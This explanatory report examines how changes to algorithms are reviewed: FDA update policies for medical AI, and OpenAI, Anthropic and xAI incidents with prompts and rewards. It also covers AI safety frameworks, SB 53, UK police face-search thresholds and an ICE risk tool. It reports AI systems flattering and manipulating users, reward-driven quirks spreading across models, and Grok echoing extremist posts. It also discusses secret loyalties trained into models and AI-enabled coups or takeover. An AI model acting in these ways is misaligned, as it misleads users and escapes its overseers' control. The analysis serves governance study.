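Strict policies delay good updates as well as bad ones. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the developer retrained a model as more data arrived. Under every policy that allowed updates, the model ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%, while a model that never changed stayed at 57.4%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when the developer could release every update and 82.5% under the two strictest policies. If a developer's updates are nearly all improvements, a strict policy means months of worse diagnoses for patients. A regulator has to choose the policy before it knows what kind of developer it is dealing with.

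The strict policies also failed when conditions kept changing, so that different versions were better in different periods. Their average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a later paper, explains that the earlier error limits hold only if the data stay statistically the same, and looks for policies that can cope with shifts. This is a serious limitation because hospitals' scanners, patients and treatments change. The simulations also measured accuracy, not patient outcomes.

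The FDA has worked with Feng since December 2020 on safe ways to approve updates, as described in its *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. The agency's guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. In the simulations, each comparison failed in cases where the other worked, so using both is much safer than using either alone.

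The guidance leaves the size of the margin to each company's plan. Afdideh and colleagues criticise this lack of numerical thresholds and offer software, called AEGIS, that applies whatever limits a company sets. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and deliberately altered some of the data. One retrained version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, above the fixed minimum of 66%, but AEGIS still referred it to clinicians because it was more than the permitted 1.5 points below the original's 72.3%. Sensitivity had also fallen by nearly 11 points from the previous version's 80.9%, although specificity had risen from 88.1% to 95.0%. It was reasonable to refer the version because doctors should judge whether that trade was a good one.

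US law also limits bio-creep between products. Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the new device must be equivalent to the older one as it was before any changes were made under the plan. A gradual decline in one product therefore doesn't lower the standard for its competitors, at least until the FDA clears the changed version in a later submission.

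### Wide plans and narrow plans

Companies have good reason to list as many future changes as the FDA will accept, because each one could save them a submission. But the FDA has to decide whether the planned tests would catch a harmful change that nobody has built yet. It can do this for a plan to add age, sex and lung capacity, because a reviewer can ask specific questions, such as what the program will do when a patient hasn't had a breathing test. The reviewer wouldn't know which questions to ask about a plan to add "any useful clinical data".

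A narrow plan is easier to judge but may soon fail to cover the changes a company wants to make. If a new blood test improved the diagnosis of IPF and the plan didn't mention it, the company would have to go back to the FDA, and patients would have to wait. The company might also choose a weaker change that the plan covers over a better one that it doesn't.

Narrow plans can also become an excuse for not testing. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that measuring what each new input contributed would have required versions of the model outside the plan's scope. But a plan limits what a company may release, not what it may test internally, so IMVARIA could have compared versions with and without each input and released only the one the plan allowed.

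The FDA accepts that more thorough testing can support a broader plan. What a plan allows should also depend on how quickly the company can learn whether an update worked. A laboratory can check an automated blood count against a standard method almost immediately, so it would find a bad update quickly. Feng and colleagues contrast this with a blood test for early cancer, where confirmation may take up to 30 months. If the company updated that test every month, it could release 30 versions before it had full results for the first. A plan for such a device should allow few changes and few updates.

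They also conclude that their two strict policies can't limit errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts could examine the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. This would make a fairly wide plan more acceptable, because a mistake in the plan would last only until the next review. But if each review made the current version the new standard, the losses could start to add up again, only more slowly. Comparing the device with the best earlier version, on patients the company hasn't used before, would avoid that.

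## How do AI developers review changes to prompts, training rewards and stated aims?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to review changes to their chatbots. Nobody outside the company has to authorise a new system prompt or training reward the way the FDA authorises a plan for a medical device. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each described parts of their review process, mainly after a change went wrong. Each company chose what to disclose, and outsiders can check only some of it.

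### OpenAI's reward for pleasing users

A chatbot learns much of its behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. Adding a signal or changing the weight of an existing one can change how the model behaves on almost any topic.

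In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

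A made-up example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply candidly or flatter the user. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Engineers want to add two new signals, one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one that rewards replies that feel personal. Both score the candid reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

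| Reward mixture | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% main signal, 20% from either new signal | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 60% main signal, 20% from each new signal | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Training favours flattery over candour only when the engineers add both new signals, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined update before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job is to talk to each new model at length, said it felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules discouraged the behaviour.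 Managers had to weigh the good test results against the unease of a few testers. They launched the update, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ones. If people enjoy flattery at the time, a model that flatters them will do well on that measure. A bank's validators would want a measure that the developers hadn't used to build the model.

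It's less obvious how the managers should have responded to the testers. Experts may well say that something feels off about many updates that turn out fine, so a company that let any tester veto a launch would also hold back good updates. A sensible middle course would have been to delay the launch for a few days and turn the vague complaint into a specific test. For example, staff could have given both versions 200 questions in which the user is plainly wrong and counted how often each version agreed with the user.

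The reversal went fairly well. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see the model was misbehaving. They edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then spent about a day restoring the previous version of the model. The prompt edit was in effect an emergency change, and it worked as a stopgap because replacing a prompt takes much less time than replacing a model.

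### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a tool in which its Claude models write and edit software. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse, though they described quite different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change to users inside the program. The tests were accurate, but the company misjudged what users wanted. Users could switch back with a command, yet most kept the default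 even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company restored the high setting on 7 April.

The change of 26 March contained a programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

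On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt because its newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The line told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

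A drop of that size is hard to detect. Suppose a model completes 70% of coding tasks, and engineers try 200 tasks with the new line and another 200 without it. Chance alone could easily shift the difference between the two results by up to 9 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%, they would need about 3,750 tasks for each version. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, but engineers using a small set of tests could still miss a real decline. One bad result among many tests can also be due to chance. Removing the line was still reasonable, since Anthropic lost little by doing so.

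The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April, and they affected different groups of users. Anthropic therefore saw scattered complaints that looked like normal variation in feedback. A dated list of changes, with the users each one reached, would help engineers sort such complaints. Keeping a small random group on the old settings would help more, because engineers could see whether everyone else was getting worse results.

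### xAI's unreviewed edits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the edit without asking anyone. xAI reversed it, and Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should" because the company had left its prompts open to view. That is only partly right. Openness allowed strangers to find the edit, but xAI had let one employee make it, and Grok had already followed the instruction in public.

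On 14 May, Grok began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites questions about a streaming service's name and a baseball player's salary. Someone had again edited the prompt, this time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI acknowledged that the person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, so its tools still allowed changes without review.

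xAI promised new safeguards. Less than two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the episode to the failure in May. The cause this time was an update to program code on 7 July, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI no longer intended to use. eWeek reported that they told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. When a post was extremist, Grok tended to copy it.

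Knight Capital lost its money in a similar way, when a new release reactivated an old function that nobody had deleted. For prompts, this means that reviewing edits to the prompt file isn't enough, because other code can add text to the prompt before the model reads it. A safer check would compare the complete instructions the model receives with the approved version, which would catch both rogue and accidental edits.

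Even a perfect comparison of the text would not show how the model responds to it. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model. If he was right, harmless-looking wording could still produce terrible answers, and reviewers would have to run the model with the new prompt as well as read it.

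### Did the companies keep their promises?

All three companies promised changes, and the public evidence on what followed is uneven.

| Company | Promise | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Let behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when user trials look good | OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, but an odd habit spread through later models |
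| Anthropic, April 2026 | Run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and release changes that might make Claude less capable gradually | A user claimed that brevity instructions remained in the prompt |
| xAI, May 2025 | Publish Grok's prompts | xAI was publishing them in July 2025 |
| xAI, May 2025 | Prevent employees from changing the prompt without review | Old instructions reached Grok through a code update |
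| xAI, May 2025 | Have a team watch for bad answers around the clock | The July update stayed live for 16 hours |

The evidence is clearest for xAI's promise to publish. On 15 July 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) linked to public records of two edits to the prompt of Grok 4, xAI's next model. Grok 4 had searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and it had sometimes looked up Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. xAI added instructions against both behaviours, and anyone could read the exact wording. Most chatbot users get less disclosure than this, but the records show only that xAI kept its promise that summer.

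The round-the-clock monitoring looks less successful. Grok was posting in public, and its praise for Hitler was an obvious fault. If the monitoring team existed by July, it either noticed late or lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported that a Reddit user had found the verbosity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. That claim is weak, because Anthropic had promised to remove only specific word limits, and the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", aren't those limits. The article also mentions a stronger complaint, that Anthropic had published test results with one prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users. Customers who had relied on those results had no way to know that they might no longer apply.

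### A newer case, with goblins

An unplanned change in model behavior tested OpenAI's promise within months. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that launch. Staff found this odd but not alarming, and looked for the cause only when the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

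They traced it to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the data sets that staff examined, it scored responses that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than responses to the same task that didn't.

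OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate with and without that personality. One reason is probably that OpenAI trains models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so later models could learn the habit without receiving the reward. A reviewer who tested only Nerdy responses would have missed the increase in other responses.

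The case also shows why rewards are hard to roll back. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid them. A company that wants to undo a reward therefore needs to know which later training data came from models trained with that reward.

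Launching GPT-5.5 with a fondness for goblins was a reasonable decision, since the habit is harmless. A small preference for agreeing with users would be more worrying if it spread in the same way, because each reply could look fine. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's evaluations now include sycophancy, so OpenAI has filled the specific gap from 2025. But nobody had thought to test for goblins. OpenAI found the habit because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creature words asked colleagues to include them in the check. Companies will still need people who notice odd behavior and managers who take them seriously.

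### Who can change the written aims?

Reviewers can compare a model's behavior with the company's written aims. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, states how models should behave, which rules users can override, and whose instructions take priority in a conflict. A user who wants insulting jokes can override the default against abuse, but no user can override the rules against helping to build a bomb.

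Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. The company publishes the Spec and has released tests that cover as many of its rules as possible. For an earlier version, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Their comments led to some edits, although OpenAI acknowledged that the group didn't yet represent broad public opinion.

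This process is more open than the one most companies use for their internal rules. But OpenAI's description does not name the approvers or explain what happens when they disagree. Outsiders can see that the text changed, but not whether the head of safety supported the change or was overruled.

If training teaches a model something the Spec forbids, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and adjusts either the model or the Spec. Editing the Spec is sometimes right, because real use can reveal that a rule was foolish. But it also costs much less than retraining, so a company under pressure may be tempted to redefine a fault as intended behaviour. One simple protection would be to require a separate approval, with published reasons, whenever a rule changes after a model has broken it.

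The Spec's main limit is that it doesn't control the training rewards. It already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI trained a sycophantic model without changing the text. Reviewers therefore have to examine the text and the training separately.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of how Claude should act and why, and it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. Anthropic uses the text in training, so amending it can change the model's objective. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company called the text a living document and said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but it gave no procedure for approving amendments. A good record would name the approvers and state which version Anthropic used to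 train each model.

### Safety frameworks and SB 53

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take. These frameworks work like thresholds for the company's own decisions. For example, if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the framework may require stronger security before release. A company that weakens its framework can release a model it would otherwise have held back, without changing the model.

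Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, from October 2024, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic (2026) replaced that version in February and published its reasons, which included a wish to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes a log of earlier versions.

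Some of the amendments added checks on management. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another check. The board and the Trust must both approve a decision by Anthropic to go ahead if it relies partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Without that check, managers could justify almost any release by arguing that a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

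OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar difficulty. Its April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The rule is understandable, but two competing companies could each lower their standards, citing the other's release as the reason.

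California now regulates such changes to a limited extent. Most of the duties in Senate Bill 53 (reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

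The law requires a company to explain a material modification to its framework, but not to get outside approval. It doesn't define "material modification", and it doesn't stop a company from lowering its standards. Suppose a framework requires outside experts to test each model before release. The company deletes that requirement on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It has probably met the deadline, although the public learns of the change four weeks after the release. The company must also publish a report on the model by the release date that includes how far outside evaluators were involved, so an attentive reader could notice their absence sooner.

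A rule like the European Banking Authority's draft rule for banks that loosen their validation would work better here. It would let an AI company tighten its framework immediately but require it to announce any loosening in advance.

The penalties are also modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the threshold covers. Publicity probably matters more to the companies than the fine. A false statement about compliance is itself a violation, which gives employees and journalists specific claims to check.

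SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Sycophancy in ChatGPT, forgetfulness in Claude Code and antisemitic output from Grok would almost certainly fall outside the law. For everyday changes to prompts and rewards, users still depend on the companies' own review.

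### Should one person be able to change a model's aims?

xAI's failures in February and May 2025 raise the question of how much one person should be able to change alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, give the most serious reason for limiting that power. People who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader might no longer need their consent. Power would then depend largely on whom the AI systems obeyed.

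They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly build systems that are loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might stay hidden while armies and ministries adopted the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Their remedies include published rules for what AI systems may do, independent audits of models and training data, and security that holds even against senior executives. It follows that no single person, including the chief executive, should be able to change a powerful model's aims unnoticed and without anyone else's agreement.

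The xAI cases support part of this argument. They show that one employee could change what a widely used chatbot told the public despite a written review rule, but they don't show that anyone could seize power this way. Users noticed the February edit because xAI had left the prompt open to view, and the May edit because Grok's public answers were so strange. A secret loyalty would be much harder to find, since a model could behave normally until the loyalty mattered. Reviewing the system prompt wouldn't protect against a loyalty trained into the weights.

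Emergencies need speed. OpenAI's staff rewrote ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night, and waiting for a committee meeting on Monday would have prolonged the harm. A rule against acting alone can still allow a fast response, because it requires only one more person, who can be on call. The rule need not cover switching a system off or rolling it back, since neither gives the model a new aim.

Dual approval protects against a rogue employee much better than against an owner, because a second approver is not much use if the first can dismiss them. An engineer who reports to the chief executive will find it hard to refuse the chief executive's edit. Musk's post about working on Grok's prompt himself suggests that this situation is realistic, though it doesn't show that he skipped review. To restrain an owner, the second approver needs a secure position, as a director or trustee might have,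 and the deployment software has to block any change that lacks both approvals. Even then, an owner who controls the board may be able to replace the approver.

Written limits on the model have a similar weakness. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. If Claude has learned that rule well, it could refuse an order that a human assistant might have refused. But whoever controls training can remove the rule from the next version, so the rule is secure only if the process for amending it is.

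People also disagree about whether limiting human control would make AI systems themselves more dangerous. If a model developed harmful aims of its own, a company might need to correct it quickly, and extra approvals could slow the correction. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that preventing a one-person takeover also makes an AI takeover less likely. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the systems with seizing power and can't easily use other people to keep them under control, which would give a misaligned system its best opportunity. The same commenter added that if AI systems seized a country and then handed power to the person who had asked, this would be evidence that alignment was working. Both arguments are speculative, and neither comes with data.

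SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification "by internal or external parties", so it covers insiders. But an order from the chief executive may count as authorised, and the provision doesn't mention system prompts, so a company could comply in full while one person kept the power to change its models' objectives.

Requiring a second person to approve changes makes sense however likely a coup is. For ordinary edits, approval takes perhaps an hour of a colleague's time, and the rule would have stopped xAI's February edit if the software had enforced it and the colleague had objected. A mistake or abuse in changing the aims of the most capable models could affect far more people, so it seems reasonable to require agreement for those changes from someone the company's leaders can't easily dismiss.

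## What happened when public agencies changed a threshold or an option out of public view?

Users caught xAI's prompt edits because they could see Grok's prompt or its answers. A changed setting in a police database or an immigration tool is much harder to notice because each affected person sees only the outcome of their own case. In the UK, police chiefs made a biased face search stricter, then reversed the decision a month later. The data regulator learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the US, immigration officials stopped their risk tool from recommending release, and the share of people released fell by about half.

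### A stricter face search, reversed the next month

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take when they detain someone. An officer uploads a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software scores how closely each custody photo resembles it and returns those that score above a threshold.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a review commissioned by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had found that facial recognition searches were more likely to suggest the wrong person when the image being searched showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold for a possible match. Wilding and Boffey, citing the council's documents, reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches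 returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and police chiefs reversed the decision the following month. According to the documents, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The forces' complaint was reasonable, because 4,200 of every 10,000 searches no longer produced a lead. Some of the lost leads would have pointed to the right person and others to an innocent lookalike. Whether the stricter setting was a mistake depends largely on what share were correct. The police could have estimated that share by checking a few hundred results that only the old setting returned. The published figures cover leads, not correct identifications, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone made this check.

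### What the search got wrong at each setting

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the database's Cognitec software. Researchers used photos of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photos, split evenly among Asian, Black and white men and women. The database contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match was therefore wrong.

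| Threshold | Found the right person, when in the database | Returned a wrong match, when not: everyone | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the volunteers' photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 led to about 2 more missed people in every 100 and removed nearly all the wrong matches. But those photos were mostly sharp and well framed. Blurred images from a crime scene would probably give true matches lower scores, so police would miss more of them at the same threshold.

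At the 0.80 setting, wrong matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, a ratio that press reports often repeat. At 0.70 the ratio is only about 5, but 72% of searches for Black women return a wrong match, compared with 10% at 0.80. A reviewer who looked only at the ratio would choose the more harmful setting. The almost 100-fold ratio is also imprecise, since 0.1% of the searches for white women is probably a single wrong match. The overall gap between white people and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance.

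At the strictest setting, 0.90, the search made no wrong matches for any group, but it found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database and only 83% of the Black men. Police using that setting would identify suspects from some groups less often than others.

A wrong match mainly affects the person in the custody photo, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the race and sex of these people, assuming the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly listed as the best match and White men 29%, although Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in its data and White men for 69%.

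The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's setting, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. Across that range, the rate of wrong matches for Black women runs from 10% to 72%, so readers can infer very little about the setting's errors from its success rate alone. The real rates could also differ from the test results because the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test one and has a different mix of people.

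### Human checks, late notice and a delayed replacement

Officials defend the searches by saying that the software doesn't decide anything. The Home Office describes search results as intelligence, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check before anyone acts. If those checks work well, a low threshold mostly creates extra work for staff. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

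The police inspectorate has since found gaps in those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectorate's November 2026 report, which found that some investigators didn't know the results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied on them too heavily and taken inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The missing logs make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring.

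The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, might have asked about such gaps earlier. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, dated 5 December 2025, said that the office had learned of the bias only the week before. The deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Before the ICO learned of the bias, the police inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported in spring 2025. It isn't public whether the inspectors knew about the bias at the time.

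The Home Office responded to the findings by buying a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in laboratory tests the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and made no wrong matches, for any group, across a range of settings. The Home Office planned to test it in police work in early 2026 and expected it to be in use that year. Inspectors were still reporting bias in the search in November 2026, and the Home Office doesn't appear to have announced that the new algorithm has replaced the old one.

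The stricter threshold probably hasn't been restored either. CaraComp reports that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The inspectors may have counted differently from the police chiefs, but 74% is hard to reconcile with the 14% of searches that returned matches under the stricter threshold.

The government intends to create an independent body with powers to monitor police use of biometrics and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026. The body could prevent a repeat of this case only if police had to tell it when they lowered a threshold, or if it could check the settings itself.

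### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. Since 2012, an automated tool has scored how likely each person is to flee or endanger the public. The tool used to recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Officers and supervisors made the final decision.

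On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. It also cut the number of cases the tool referred to supervisors by about two-thirds. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect using regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and after a sudden change. A researcher typically fits one trend to the earlier decisions and another to the later ones, then measures the gap between the two trends on the day of the change. People ICE arrested on 2 June should be much like those it arrested on 8 June, so a sudden jump is more likely to come from the change than from a difference in the people.

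ICE's releases, including release on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention for many people it would previously have treated differently, but officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

Officers had always been free to disagree with the tool. Before the change, they overrode well over half of its release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Human review could therefore correct the tool when it was too lenient, but did little to correct it when it was too harsh.

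### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The design separates sudden changes from gradual ones well. The Trump administration had been tightening immigration enforcement since January 2017, and a slow decline in releases over those months would appear in the trend rather than as a jump on 5 June.

The removal of the release recommendation, the cut in referrals and any changes to the flight-risk scores all took effect on the same day, so Hausman could not measure how much the scores contributed compared with the recommendations. If managers also told officers that day to release fewer people, the jump in detention would include the effect of that instruction. Hausman's data lacked demographic details, so he couldn't test whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. A fall in releases also doesn't show whether the extra people in detention would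 have fled or harmed anyone.

The method is also most reliable close to the date of the change, and effects can fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used a similar design to study a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but the effect didn't last beyond two months.

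ICE officers may follow a tool more closely than judges do, because they answer to supervisors. In one study of criminal bail that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half of the tool's detention recommendations. He also cites research in which changed recommendations had large effects on bail decisions, so such tools influence decisions outside ICE too. The size of the effect probably depends on how safe officials feel disagreeing with the tool.

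### Nineteen versions in about four years

The 2017 change followed many earlier ones. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) counted 19 versions of the tool in use between 2012 and 2016, across 1.4 million cases. The Obama administration had hoped the tool would nudge officers towards less punitive decisions. Officers often objected, and the administration repeatedly added, removed and reweighted risk factors to reduce their objections.

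Reducing officers' objections was a poor target, because officers objected more often when the tool rated someone low-risk than when it rated someone high-risk. An agency that edits a tool to reduce such objections will make it harsher. Similarly, a bank that acts only on its lending team's complaints will accept more applicants. The objection rate also fell from 30% to about 15% in a year while one version of the tool stayed in use unchanged, so it can't have measured only the tool's accuracy.

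Evans and Koulish (2020) found in *Manipulating Risk* that ICE had changed how its risk assessment tool scored certain crimes and where it set the cut-offs between risk levels. As a result, some characteristics that had counted as a low danger now counted as a moderate one. ICE also narrowed the range of cases in which the tool recommended release or bond, and left more cases to supervisors.

The researchers needed information requests, a lawsuit and more than six years to establish this. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, first replied that it had no records on how the tool calculated risk, but eventually released the scoring rules, training material and memos to officers about major changes. The researchers had also asked for the evidence behind the risk factors, their weights and later edits, but received nothing that explained where the scoring came from. Someone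 may have tested the tool, but the absence of this evidence even after a lawsuit is a bad sign.

Once they had the rules, Evans and Koulish found a plain legal error. The tool treated people with certain charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had excluded those charges. Any immigration lawyer with access to the rules might have spotted the mistake years earlier.

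### Why a threshold is a policy

Police chiefs can use the laboratory's results to see how many more suspects they would find at 0.75 than at 0.85, and how many more innocent people they would list. But a test can't determine which setting to choose, because someone has to decide how many wrongly listed people are acceptable for each extra suspect. That decision is a judgement about fairness and public safety, and it applies to everyone the system searches for or assesses, as a written rule would.

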